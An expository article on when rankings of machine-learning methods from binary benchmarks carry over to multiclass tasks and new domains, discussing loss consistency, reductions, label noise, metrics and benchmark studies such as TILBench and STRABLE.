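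Whether the methods differ depends on the number of labels the model handles, which can be smaller than the number of options in the underlying problem. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* is about predicting which program will solve a hard computing problem fastest. Its six datasets offer between 2 and 11 programs, but its classifiers are binary, so the researchers implemented only least confidence and noted that the other two rules would behave identically.

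This equivalence affects only comparisons among the three rules. Binary datasets can still show whether uncertainty sampling beats picking examples at random. They can also distinguish between methods that multiply the uncertainty score by another quantity, such as how typical the example is. The three scores rank examples identically but differ in value, so the products can rank them differently.

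### Learners that fit the training data equally well

Many learning methods are versions of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The researcher fixes a set of candidate rules, and the learner returns one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Often several rules tie, and ERM allows the learner to return any of them.

With two classes, the choice among the best-fitting rules matters little, at least in the worst case. The amount of data a learner needs depends on the VC dimension of the candidate set, the largest number of items that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2014) restates the classical result that every ERM learner needs roughly the same number of examples. If one candidate rule is perfect, any two ERM learners' data requirements differ by a factor of at most a constant times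 ln(1/ε), where ε is the error rate the researcher will accept. For a 5% error rate, ln(1/ε) is about 3.

They then show that this fails with many classes. Their example can be retold with a company of 1,000 employees that may have a secret committee. Every member wears a badge that lists the whole committee, and everybody else wears a blank badge. The learner sees the badges of some randomly chosen employees and has to predict everyone's badge. Each possible committee, including one with no members, is a candidate rule.

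Suppose there is no committee, so every badge in the training data is blank. Two learners can both fit this data perfectly:

- The good learner assumes that there is no committee unless a badge in the training data lists one. It is right about everybody.
- The bad learner concludes that the committee consists of exactly the employees whose badges were not in the training data. It makes no training errors, but it is wrong about every employee it has not been shown.

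After 60 examples, the bad learner is wrong about at least 94% of the company. The good learner does well even when there is a committee, because a single member's badge lists the whole committee, and if no member turns up in the sample, the committee is probably small. Daniely and colleagues show that (1/ε) × ln(1/δ) examples are enough for the good learner, where ε is the error rate and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a 5% error rate and a 5% chance of failure, that is 60 examples, whether the company has a thousand employees or infinitely many. In the infinite case, no amount of data guarantees a low error for the bad learner.

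If badges read only "member" or "not a member", the task would be binary and the good learner would lose its advantage. A member's badge would give no information about who else was on the committee, so a learner that predicted "not a member" for everyone else would fail badly whenever the committee was large. Every ERM learner would fail on some committee until it had received a large share of the badges.

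The example needs an enormous number of labels, one for each possible committee. Daniely and colleagues measure the gap with two extensions of the VC dimension. The Natarajan dimension sets a minimum on the data any learner needs, and the graph dimension determines how much the worst ERM learner needs. In the example they are 1 and 1,000. The two dimensions are equal on two classes, and with K classes the graph dimension is at most 4.67 × log₂(K) times the Natarajan dimension. That limit is about 7 times for three classes and 16 for ten, so the theory allows a gap on ordinary multiclass tasks but doesn't predict a large one. The gap also largely closes when the candidate set treats all label names alike, or when the learner predicts only labels that appeared in its training data, as the good learner does.

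Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, prove the stronger result that on some multiclass problems, no ERM learner is close to the best possible. In the story, suppose everybody knows that the committee contains exactly half the company, and the learner is tested only on employees outside it. An ERM learner has to name 500 members, and after seeing a few blank badges it can only guess, so it wrongly names many of the people it is tested on. A learner that answers "no committee" makes no mistakes, although that answer cannot be the true rule. They also find that some ERM learners for linear classifiers, which researchers do use, need more data by a factor that depends on the number of labels.

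These results are relevant to comparing methods that share a set of candidate rules but break ties differently, such as two ways of training the same network that both reach zero training errors. They have little bearing on comparisons between methods with different candidate sets, such as linear classifiers and decision trees. The theorem concerns the worst case over all datasets, so two ERM learners can still score differently on a particular binary dataset. For example, A could lead B by 3.0 points.

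### When no label has a majority

Directly minimising the number of training errors usually takes too much computation, so researchers train with a surrogate loss, a penalty that is easier to minimise. A surrogate is consistent if, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also gives the lowest possible error rate, which comes from giving every item its most probable label. An item can have several probable labels because annotators disagree or its features omit relevant information.

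The support vector machine's surrogate is the hinge loss. The penalty is 1 minus the correct label's lead in score over the other label, or zero if the lead is more than 1. To handle several classes, Crammer and Singer measured the lead over the highest-scoring wrong label.

Suppose an item's true label is the first with probability p, and the remaining probability is shared among the others. A model that puts the first label's score ahead of all the rest by t, where t is between 0 and 1, pays 1 − t when the first label is correct and 1 + t when another one is. Its expected penalty is

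p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 + t) = 1 + t(1 − 2p)

If p is 0.6, the expected loss is 1 − 0.2t, which is lowest at a full lead of t = 1. If the three probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1 + 0.2t, which is lowest at t = 0. All the scores are then equal, so the prediction is a guess even though the first label is the most probable. This can't happen with two classes, because the more probable label always has a probability of at least one half.

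Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, worked out which multiclass extensions of binary methods remain consistent. They combined four extensions with the hinge loss, the squared hinge loss, and an exponential loss, all of which are consistent on two classes.

| Extension, and what it penalises | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
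| Crammer–Singer: a short lead over the best wrong label | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weston–Watkins: a short lead over each wrong label, added up | Fails | Consistent | Consistent |
| Lee–Lin–Wahba: high scores for wrong labels, with all scores summing to zero | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| A low score for the correct label only, with all scores summing to zero | Fails | Fails | Fails |

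The Weston–Watkins hinge fails less often than the Crammer–Singer one. When the label probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it correctly puts the first label ahead. When they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the expected penalty is 1.65 if the first label scores one point above both others, but only 1.60 if the first two labels tie one point above the third. The model therefore ties the first two, and a random choice between them is right 40% of the time instead of 45%. Working through the possible orderings of three classes shows that this happens only when no label has a probability above a half and the second most probable label has a probability above a third.

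Doğan, Glasmachers and Igel (*A Unified View on Multi-class Support Vector Classification*, 2016) tested nine multiclass machines that all solve the same problem when there are two classes. In one artificial task, they placed points on a circle divided into three sectors, one per class, then reassigned 90% of the labels at random. Each point had a 40% chance of keeping its true label and a 30% chance of getting each of the other two. The Crammer–Singer machine guessed at random, as the formula predicts, and so did two others that use only the largest violation, but the Weston–Watkins machine still found the sectors.

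But consistency did not predict the winner. On the same circle with no label noise, the consistent Lee–Lin–Wahba machine failed, because its loss sets a separate requirement for each label's score and straight boundaries cannot meet them all. Consistency assumes a more flexible model than a linear one. *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (Wang and Scott, 2020) explains the inconsistent Weston–Watkins machine's good results by proving that its loss is consistent with a different goal, sorting the labels into ranked groups with ties allowed.

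The nine machines also differed widely on real data when Doğan and colleagues used linear models. On a dataset of printed letters, accuracy ranged from 6.5% to 76.6%. Crammer–Singer was the most accurate there, 7 points ahead of Weston–Watkins, but it was 25 points behind on a dataset of forest types. With more flexible models, most of the machines were close together on most of the 12 datasets. The choice of extension therefore seems to matter most for simple models with few features.

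Inconsistency affects only items without a majority label. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach, 2021) notes that the Crammer–Singer loss is consistent whenever every item has a label with probability above one half. It also shows that the loss's general form is consistent when the penalty for a mistake is the distance between ordered labels, as when a model predicts a rating of one to five stars. So on a dataset where annotators nearly always agree, inconsistency should not be a problem whichever of these losses a paper uses.

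Researchers have several remedies for cases where no label has a majority. *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) suggests bounding the scores or capping the loss. *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) treats the tied scores as a decision to abstain, so the model answers only when one label has a majority. Researchers can also collect several labels per item and train on the majority vote, which raises the most probable label's share. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) shows that this can help with losses other than hinge losses. In its multiclass setting, where a linear model fits all but a small fraction of the data, minimizing a surrogate loss on single noisy labels can miss the best linear classifier, but training on majority votes recovers it as the number of votes grows.

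### Building a multiclass classifier from binary ones

A researcher can apply any two-class method, such as a support vector machine, to ten classes by combining binary classifiers. One-versus-rest trains a classifier to separate each class from all the others, then predicts the class whose classifier gives the highest score. One-versus-one trains a classifier for every pair of classes and combines their votes.

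The two approaches give the binary method very different data. Suppose a ten-class dataset has 10,000 training examples, 1,000 in each class.

| | Classifiers | Training examples for each | Split between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 9,000 |
| One-versus-one | 45 | 2,000 | 1,000 to 1,000 |

One-versus-rest turns a balanced ten-class dataset into binary problems with a class ratio of 1 to 9, or 1 to K − 1 for K classes. A classifier that always predicts "rest" is 90% accurate on its own binary task but useless for the ten-class one. If method A beats method B on balanced binary datasets but handles unequal classes less well, their order could reverse under one-versus-rest. Binary datasets with a 1 to 9 split would be a better guide to their ten-class ranking than balanced ones.

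One-versus-rest with a hinge loss can also fail when no label has a probability above one half. If an item's three labels have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each is less probable than the other two together, so with unlimited data all three classifiers predict "rest" with the same score. Doğan and colleagues state this as a theorem for any item without a majority label, but omit the proof. Logistic regression avoids the tie because it estimates the probabilities themselves, and 0.4 is the highest of the three.

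One-versus-one restores the most probable label's majority. When only the first two labels are possible, the first has a probability of 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and it has the same probability against the third. The most probable label wins all its pairwise contests if the classifiers are accurate enough. But each classifier trains on only a fifth of the data in this example, and most of the classifiers that vote on an item never trained on its class. The researcher also has to choose how to combine the votes. Doğan and colleagues left one-versus-one out of their comparison because the best way to combine votes depends heavily on the task.

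A ranking of binary methods on small, balanced datasets is therefore more likely to carry over to one-versus-one than to one-versus-rest. Neither conversion affects methods that handle many classes directly, such as decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks with one output per class.

### How much label noise a task can tolerate

Researchers often test methods designed for training data with wrong labels by changing a share of the labels at random. Changing the same share does much more damage with two classes than with ten.

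Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1. The true label remains the most common one for an item as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which simplifies to η < (K − 1)/K

| Classes | Noise the task can tolerate | Share of the true label at 40% noise | Share of each wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | under 67% | 60% | 20% |
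| 10 | under 90% | 60% | 4.4% |

When label noise is above the limit, the most common label is wrong, and a learner that fits the data well will learn it. In the three-class circle of Doğan and colleagues, 60% of the labels were wrong, which is under the limit of 67%. At the same noise rate on a binary task, the model would learn the two classes swapped.

A method's advantage under noise can therefore depend on the number of classes. If B is built to resist noise and A is not, B might win clearly on binary data with 40% noise, where the true label is only one and a half times as common as the wrong one. With ten classes and the same noise rate, the true label is more than 13 times as common as any wrong one, and A might do just as well as B. Methods can also differ on many classes but not on two. When the noise rate is between 50% and (K − 1)/K, the true label is still the most common but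 no longer has a majority, and the Crammer–Singer loss fails while others succeed. Binary data has no such range because (K − 1)/K is 50% when K = 2.

The higher limits apply only to noise spread evenly over the wrong labels. If annotators mislabel cats only as dogs, the limit for cats is 50%, however many other animals the dataset contains. Real annotators tend to confuse similar classes, so the limit on a real ten-class task is probably well below 90%. This does not affect comparisons on clean labels.

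### Chance levels and the weight of each class

Lucky guesses narrow the accuracy gap between two methods, and they narrow it more when there are fewer classes. On a balanced task with K classes, a guess is right 1/K of the time, so a model that works out the answer for a share q of the items and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of q + (1 − q)/K. If method A works out 70% of the answers and method B works out 60%, they score 85% and 80% on a binary task but 73% and 64% on a ten-class one. The ten-point difference between them shrinks to five points on the binary task and nine on the ten-class task.

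The chance level cannot change the order of two methods on a single dataset, since it is the same for both. It can change an average over datasets with different numbers of classes. Suppose A leads by 3 points on a binary task and B leads by 4 points on a ten-class task. On average accuracy, B is ahead by half a point. A common adjustment rescales each score so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 1:

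adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

A's 3 points then count as 0.060 and B's 4 points as 0.044, so A ranks higher. Either average is acceptable, but a paper that mixes binary and multiclass datasets should state which one it uses and whether the ranking depends on that choice.

The choice of metric can also reverse the order of methods on a single dataset. On a ten-class task, a rare class with 1% of the examples accounts for 1% of accuracy but 10% of macro-F1. In an invented test set with 800 examples of a common class and 100 of each of two rare ones, each rare class accounts for 10% of accuracy but a third of macro-F1.

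| | Common class right, of 800 | Each rare class right, of 100 | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 780 | 40 | 86% | 0.66 |
| B | 700 | 70 | 84% | 0.72 |

A's accuracy is 2 points higher than B's, but B's macro-F1 is 6 points higher if each method splits its errors on the common class evenly between the rare ones and labels every rare example it misses as common.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can also disagree on a binary dataset if one class is much larger than the other, but on balanced binary data they are usually almost equal. For example, a model that is right on 90% of one class and 70% of the other has an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 0.798. Results on balanced binary datasets therefore can't show which of two methods is better at finding rare classes, which is often the reason for using macro-F1 on a multiclass task.

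## Measured changes in ranking between binary and multiclass tasks

A ranking from binary tasks might not hold with more classes, for the reasons given in the last section. Finding out how often it fails requires running the same methods on both kinds of task, and few researchers have done this.

### Rare classes in tables of data

Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, compared how methods rank on binary and multiclass tasks. Their benchmark, TILBench, tests 41 methods on 34 binary and 23 multiclass data tables in which some classes are much rarer than others, as in fraud detection. They gave each method 20 tuning attempts, repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, and averaged the macro-F1 scores.

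The baseline is plain XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Data-level methods change the training data and then train XGBoost on it. SMOTE, for example, creates new items of a rare class by interpolating between real ones. Algorithm-level methods usually leave the data alone and penalize mistakes on rare classes more heavily. Ensemble methods train many models, often on rebalanced samples, and combine their predictions.

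| Method | Type | Binary rank (macro-F1) | Multiclass rank (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfPacedEnsemble | Ensemble | 1 (73.9) | 24 (70.5) |
| XGBoostWCE | Algorithm-level | 2 (73.0) | 10 (74.6) |
| BalanceCascadeEnsemble | Ensemble | 5 (72.5) | 25 (69.3) |
| XGBoostCost | Algorithm-level | 10 (69.9) | 2 (75.8) |
| SMOTE | Data-level | 14 (68.0) | 1 (75.8) |
| XGBoost | Reference | 31 (60.9) | 9 (74.6) |
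| TomekLinks | Data-level | 32 (60.2) | 6 (75.0) |
| RUSBoost | Ensemble | 39 (50.8) | 41 (50.4) |

SelfPacedEnsemble led SMOTE by 5.9 points on the binary datasets and trailed it by 5.4 on the multiclass ones. Between the two full rankings, 269 of the 820 pairs of methods swap order, which gives a tau of 0.34. Rankings from groups of only five datasets agreed better in the activity benchmark (a tau of 0.52), although the methods there were so different that the comparison is rough.

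SMOTE's first place means little by itself, because it beat XGBoostCost by 0.01 points and the ten best multiclass methods were within 1.3 points of each other, about as much as the scores varied between seeds. SelfPacedEnsemble fell by much more than that.

Whole families of methods changed places too.

| Average macro-F1 | XGBoost | Data-level | Algorithm-level | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
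| Binary | 60.9 | 60.8 | 68.4 | 64.0 |
| Multiclass | 74.6 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 63.6 |

Ensembles averaged 3 points above plain XGBoost on binary tasks and 11 points below it on multiclass ones. The ensembles' average was nearly the same on both, while XGBoost's was 14 points higher on multiclass tasks, so much of the change comes from XGBoost, the reference method, doing badly on the binary datasets. Its scores also varied more on binary tasks, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points, compared with 1.6 on multiclass ones.

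Tuning may be part of the reason. Liu and Luo chose settings on a tenth of the training data. The binary ecoli dataset has 336 items, about 35 of them in the rare class, so the tuning sample would contain about three rare items. Any method that handles rare classes explicitly will look good beside a reference that sometimes misses them entirely. With steadier tuning, the ensembles' lead on binary tasks might shrink.

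The choice of metric affected the rankings as much as the type of task did. Liu and Luo also ranked the methods by G-mean, which combines how much of each class a model finds with how well it avoids assigning other items to that class. On the binary datasets, the ensemble UnderBagging ranked first by G-mean and 28th by macro-F1. This 27-place gap on the same data compares with the 23 places SelfPacedEnsemble lost between binary and multiclass tasks.

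### Estimating the share of each class

Quantification means estimating the share of items in each class, rather than labeling each item. A company might use it to find what share of this month's reviews are complaints. Counting a classifier's predictions gives a biased answer when the shares have changed since training, so quantification methods correct the count.

The basic correction for two classes uses the classifier's known error rates:

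estimated share = (share labelled positive − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a classifier labels 40% of reviews as complaints, catches 80% of real complaints and wrongly flags 20% of the others. The estimated share of complaints is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 33%. The Median Sweep method repeats this calculation at many decision thresholds and takes the median.

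Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, ran 24 methods on 40 binary datasets and 20 of the methods on 17 multiclass datasets with three to five classes. They varied the class shares between training and test data. Their main measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares of all classes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

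| Method | How it handles several classes | Average error, binary | Average error, multiclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Sweep | Each class against the rest | 0.105 | 0.445 |
| DyS | Each class against the rest | 0.113 | 0.457 |
| GPAC | All classes at once | 0.107 | 0.289 |
| Energy distance | All classes at once | 0.139 | 0.288 |
| EM | All classes at once | 0.134 | 0.284 |

Median Sweep, DyS and a close relative of Median Sweep had the three best average ranks on binary data. GPAC's average error on binary data was nearly as low as Median Sweep's because Median Sweep failed badly on one dataset. With more classes, Median Sweep and DyS fell well behind. Both have to estimate each class's share separately and then rescale the estimates to add up to 1, whereas GPAC solves one set of equations for all the shares together.

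The results on several classes also depended more on tuning. The main experiments used the same untuned logistic regression in every method that needed a classifier. When Schumacher and colleagues tuned the classifiers, the methods that did best on binary data didn't improve, and some got slightly worse. On multiclass data, most methods improved, and EM and Friedman's method, which both handle all classes at once, moved ahead of the rest. A researcher who tested only binary data could therefore wrongly conclude that tuning doesn't matter for multiclass tasks.

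### Learning from comparisons instead of labels

In a third case, an apparent collapse started from a weak binary result. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, trained classifiers on comparisons instead of labels. Some comparisons stated that two items belong to the same class. Others, called triplets, stated that item X is more like Y than like Z.

Two existing methods, Tuplet and Triplet, use comparisons between items to train a network that places similar items close together. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the items into clusters. The new method estimates each item's class probabilities directly. Class names can't be inferred from comparisons, so the researchers matched predicted groups to real classes in whichever way gave the highest accuracy.

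| Method | Average accuracy, 20 binary datasets | Average accuracy, 10 datasets with 4 to 26 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tuplet | 61% | 31% |
| Triplet | 56% | 33% |
| New method | 69% | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues say that Tuplet does relatively well on binary data, arguably better than Triplet, and then "drops miserably" with more classes. Its advantage over Triplet on binary data is small. It won on 11 of the 20 datasets, and the largest gap, 97% against 58%, came on a dataset where 97% of the items have the same label. A program that gave every item the more common label would have matched or beaten Tuplet on 13 of the 20. Scoring by the best match between groups and classes also guarantees at least 50% with two classes, even for a method that has learned almost nothing.

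The number of classes also changes how much Tuplet and Triplet have to learn from. A triplet is useful to them only if exactly one of Y and Z belongs to X's class. With K equally common classes, the share of random triplets that qualify is

2 × (1/K) × (1 − 1/K)

which is 50% for two classes, 18% for ten and 7% for 26. The new method can still learn something from the other triplets. On a set of handwritten digits with ten classes, it reached 95% accuracy, while Tuplet reached 18% and Triplet 23%.

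The new method beat Tuplet on 17 of the 20 binary datasets and on all ten multiclass ones, so their order mostly held, but the gap between them grew from 7 points to 43. Testing only on binary data would have ranked the two methods correctly without showing how much larger the gap was on multiclass tasks.

### A collection that kept its leaders

In the best-known comparison of classifiers, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues (2014) tested 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets. They concluded that random forests were clearly the best family, with three of the five best classifiers, followed by support vector machines, with four of the top ten. Neural networks and boosting ensembles came next.

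Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, repeated the comparison after dropping six very small datasets and merging the classes of the 65 multiclass ones into two. He made the datasets binary because software often extends two-class methods, such as support vector machines, to more classes without telling the user how, and often gives all the pairwise classifiers the same settings. This may handicap these methods against those that handle many classes directly. Gradient boosting, a strong competitor, was missing from the 2014 comparison because the software did not work on multiclass problems.

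Wainer tested 14 methods and tuned them more carefully than a study of 179 classifiers could.

| Method | Average rank of 14 | Datasets on which it was best or tied for best |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.04 | 36 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 3.36 | 24 |
| Gradient boosting | 3.41 | 25 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 4.88 | 13 |

Random forests and support vector machines, the two families that led in 2014, led again, along with gradient boosting, which was newly added. The three did not differ significantly from each other, but each was significantly better than every other method. Wainer also estimated the probability that the gaps among the three were too small to matter. His threshold was 1.12 percentage points, the typical change in a good classifier's error when he swapped the halves of a dataset used for training and testing. The probability was 83% for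 random forest against the support vector machine, and 64% to 74% for the other two pairs. These figures are probably too high, because his model assumes that a method's advantage is the same on every dataset.

Wainer's results are moderate evidence that broad families of methods keep their order when the number of classes changes. The evidence can't be stronger because 56 of the original 121 datasets were already binary, so much of the data is identical in the two studies. Wainer also changed the list of methods and the tuning, which could have hidden an effect of merging classes or created the appearance of one.

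The way he merged classes may also matter. He sorted the class names and assigned them alternately to the two sides. For images of the digits 0 to 9, this would set even digits against odd ones. Each side would then mix unrelated shapes, which a straight boundary separates poorly. The rule may therefore favour flexible methods such as random forest over linear ones, which finished in the middle of his ranking or lower.

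The activity benchmark of Burzer and colleagues gives further counter-evidence. They split their datasets at 12 classes and ranked the 19 methods separately in each group. Almost every method moved by less than two places, whereas splitting the datasets by number of sensor channels moved random forest by seven. But 28 of the 29 datasets have at least four classes, so the result covers the step from few classes to many and has almost no bearing on the step from two classes to three, where the theory in the last section predicts the sharpest change.

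### Separating the number of classes from everything else

When a ranking changes between binary and multiclass datasets, the number of classes may not be the cause. The two groups contain different data, and any other difference between them, known as a confound, could be responsible.

In TILBench, the binary and multiclass datasets are similar in size, with medians of about 4,000 and 3,200 items, but the binary datasets are generally more imbalanced. In the median binary dataset, the largest class has about ten times as many items as the smallest, compared with about five times in the median multiclass dataset. The ratio is above 50 in five binary datasets and only one multiclass dataset.

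Liu and Luo's results for separate bands of imbalance help test this explanation. Among datasets with an imbalance ratio below 10, the five best binary methods and the five best multiclass methods do not overlap. SelfPacedEnsemble came first on binary data in all three bands but did not reach the multiclass top five in any of them. Grouping by number of items gives the same separation, so neither balance nor size seems to account for the whole change. However, the bands are wide enough that imbalance still differs between binary and multiclass datasets within a band. Below a ratio of 10, the median is about 7 for the binary datasets and 4 for the multiclass ones.

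A clean way to compare rankings on binary and multiclass tasks is to use the same data twice, once with all its classes and once with the classes merged into two, so that the items, features and source stay the same. TILBench happens to contain one such pair. Satimage, a set of satellite measurements, appears with six classes in its multiclass list and two in its binary list, but one dataset is too few to support a general conclusion.

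Schumacher and colleagues come closest to a proper test, because their 17 multiclass datasets are also among their 40 binary ones. The table compares Median Sweep with GPAC on 15 of them, leaving out a set of news items and the nursery data, on which Median Sweep broke down even with two classes.

| 15 datasets | Two classes | Three to five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Median Sweep, average error | 0.097 | 0.434 |
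| GPAC, average error | 0.125 | 0.304 |
| Datasets on which Median Sweep was better | 14 | 4 |
| Datasets on which GPAC was better | 1 | 11 |

The two methods swapped places on ten datasets, and every swap favoured GPAC. McNemar's test, with datasets in place of test examples, gives a p-value of 0.002. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since the two methods are worth comparing because each did well in one of the two settings. But that selection effect can't explain such a one-sided result on the same underlying data.

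The binary and multiclass versions of the datasets still differ in more than the number of classes. Many of the 17 datasets originally had a numeric target, such as a count of hired bicycles. Schumacher and colleagues divided the range into groups separately for each version, so the two binary classes are not always made by merging the three or four multiclass ones. They also tested different class proportions in the two settings, including binary test sets with no positive items.

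A researcher who wants to know whether a binary ranking of A and B holds with more classes can run a stricter version:

1. Choose multiclass datasets by written rules, and write down how to merge the classes of each one before training anything.
2. Keep the items, the training and test split, the seeds and the tuning budget identical in the two versions.
3. Train both methods on the full labels and score them on the full labels.
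4. Merge the classes, train both methods again and score them on the merged labels.
5. Count the datasets on which A and B swap places, and in which direction.

Six swaps in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.03, the same as six wins out of six in the sign test. Collecting six swaps may take 12 datasets or more, because the ranking will not reverse on many datasets. The researcher should also repeat the comparison with new seeds.

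With almost no extra work, the researcher can take the models trained on full labels and merge their predictions at scoring time, so that confusing two classes from the same group no longer counts as an error. If the order of A and B already changes at this step, the change comes from which mistakes the methods make, since no model has been retrained. A change that appears only after retraining on merged labels comes from how the methods learn.

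Suppose the first dataset in the invented comparison began as film reviews rated one to four stars, which the researchers merged into negative and positive. A's model puts 90% of the reviews on the correct side and B's puts 87%, which is the 3.0-point lead in the table. With the original stars, A's model might give the exact rating for 60% of the reviews and B's for 64%, because B's is better at telling three stars from four. The same predictions could produce both sets of figures.

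Merging classes into a binary task can also change the class balance. Setting one class against all the others usually upsets the balance, and putting half the classes on each side can preserve it but makes each side a mixture. In satimage, the largest class is 2.45 times the size of the smallest in the six-class version and 9.28 times in the binary version. The researcher can reduce this problem by trying two different mergers, or by sampling the items so that the two sides are equal in size. If the order of methods A and B depends on which classes are merged, the binary result is partly a product of the merging, and another team could have published the opposite ranking from the same data.

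## When the ranking moves to another domain

Suppose the three datasets in the comparison of A and B all contain film reviews, and a hospital wants to know which method to use on patient records. If the hospital has labelled records, it can train new models with both methods, so it needs to know whether the methods rank in the same order on patient records. Without labels, it would have to use models already trained on film reviews, so it needs to know how well those models perform on medical text. Researchers often call both problems generalization, but the results for the two differ a great deal.

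### Separating a domain effect from noise

Methods may rank differently on hospital datasets than on others simply because there are few hospital datasets. In the activity benchmark, about a quarter of the pairs of methods swapped places between random groups of five datasets. A fair check therefore compares each domain with random groups of the same size:

1. Assign every dataset to a domain before looking at any scores.
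2. Rank the methods on the datasets from one domain, rank them again on all the other datasets, and compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings.
3. Draw a random group with the same number of datasets, ignoring domains, and compare it with the remaining datasets in the same way. Repeat this at least 200 times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the random taus as the noise band. A domain whose tau falls below the band disagrees with the rest more than its size can explain.

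With only two methods, counting wins is better than using tau. Suppose A's developers have 12 datasets, four of them from hospitals. A wins on eight and B wins on four. If B's four wins are exactly the four hospital datasets, the domain probably matters, because only one of the 495 possible groups of four contains all of B's wins. If B wins on three hospital datasets and one other, the evidence is much weaker, because a random group of four would contain at least three of B's wins about 7% of the time.

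One dataset per domain is not enough to check whether the domain affects the ranking, because a change in the ranking could come from the domain or from peculiarities of its only dataset. For example, a paper that tests on one set of film reviews, one of news articles and one of hospital records can't separate the two effects.

*STRABLE* ran a version of this check on the eight fields its 108 tables come from, such as commerce, food and education. It compared each field's ranking with the ranking on the whole benchmark, using 200 random groups of tables per field to set a noise band. Six fields fell within their bands. Education was borderline, with a tau of 0.54, and food fell below its band, with a tau of 0.27, meaning about 36% of pairs swapped order.

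The researchers conclude that the ranking is largely independent of the field. That seems a little strong, because a field with few tables has a wide band that could hide a real effect. The result for food isn't conclusive either, because even if no field had any effect, at least one of the eight would fall below its band about 18% of the time. A stricter threshold would account for the eight comparisons, but estimating it would take thousands of random draws. A plausible reason for the food result, though, is that the field includes product reviews with an unusually varied vocabulary.

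### Properties of the data can matter more than the field

*STRABLE* then grouped the tables by measurable properties of their text. For each property, it ranked the methods separately on the third of tables with the lowest values and the third with the highest.

| Property used to split the tables | Tau between the two thirds | Share of pairs that swap |
|---|---|---|
| Average words per cell | about 0.09 | 45% |
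| Number of distinct values in a text column | about 0.15 | 42% |
| Three measures of content, such as the share of words like "the" | 0.33 to 0.36 | 32% to 34% |

A swap rate of 45% is close to chance, so the ranking on tables with short entries gives almost no information about the ranking on tables with long ones. Noise can't explain this, because each third has about 36 tables, and two random groups of that size should agree at a tau of about 0.8, based on the benchmark's general trend.

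Most of the methods turn text into numbers and then pass the numbers to a separate learning program. The typical text entry is 17 characters long, often a category or a code, and simple counts of short character sequences capture most of the useful information. Large language models add little for such entries, but they help when cells contain sentences. On the five tables where free text is the main kind of entry, every large language model tested was part of a top-ten method.

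Most fields probably mix tables of both kinds, which would explain why the field made so little difference. A reader should therefore compare text lengths before comparing domains. For example, a ranking on full-length film reviews may hold better for hospital discharge letters than for one-line film comments, even though the reviews and comments belong to the same domain.

Some rankings also changed within a single domain, in the activity benchmark. Burzer and colleagues found that random forest gained seven places on datasets with many sensor channels. This may be because it uses summary statistics for each channel, so more channels give it more information. MLP-Mixer, a neural network, fell from an average rank of 8.3 on datasets with few channels to 13.4 on those with many. The three leading networks were in the top five in both groups.

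Datasets with many channels tend to have fewer participants, so the amount of data could have explained the correlation between random forest's rank and the number of channels. But when Burzer and colleagues controlled for the number of participants, the correlation weakened only from −0.67 to −0.58. How often the sensors took readings also affected the rankings. The type of device (phones and watches or others) and the setting in which people made the recordings had almost no effect.

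### The amount of training data

A new domain often has far fewer labelled examples, and a smaller training set can reverse a ranking even within one dataset. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, studied neural networks that predict a number with an estimate of its uncertainty. They trained six methods on between 30 and 500 examples from five datasets, drawing 50 random training sets at each size and scoring every model on the same test set.

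Two of the methods were Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and deep ensembles, which train several networks and combine their predictions. The table gives the estimated probability that dropout has the better average score, with dashes where the dataset was too small.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of buildings | 98% | 100% | 94% | 2% | – |
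| Strength of concrete | 91% | 84% | 83% | 45% | 95% |
| Robot arm | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yacht hulls | 13% | 1% | 0% | – | – |
| Synthetic | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the energy data, dropout was almost certainly better than ensembles with 50 training examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the yacht data, ensembles were probably better at every size, and on the robot-arm data, dropout was better at every size. A researcher who tested only one dataset at one size could have reported either method as the winner with high confidence, depending on the choice.

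These probabilities describe the average over many training sets, which is more stable than a single run. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, Zhan and colleagues were practically certain that dropout was better on average, but they estimated only a 72% chance that it would do better in a new experiment. Their tasks involve predicting numbers, and they leave open whether the same holds for classification.

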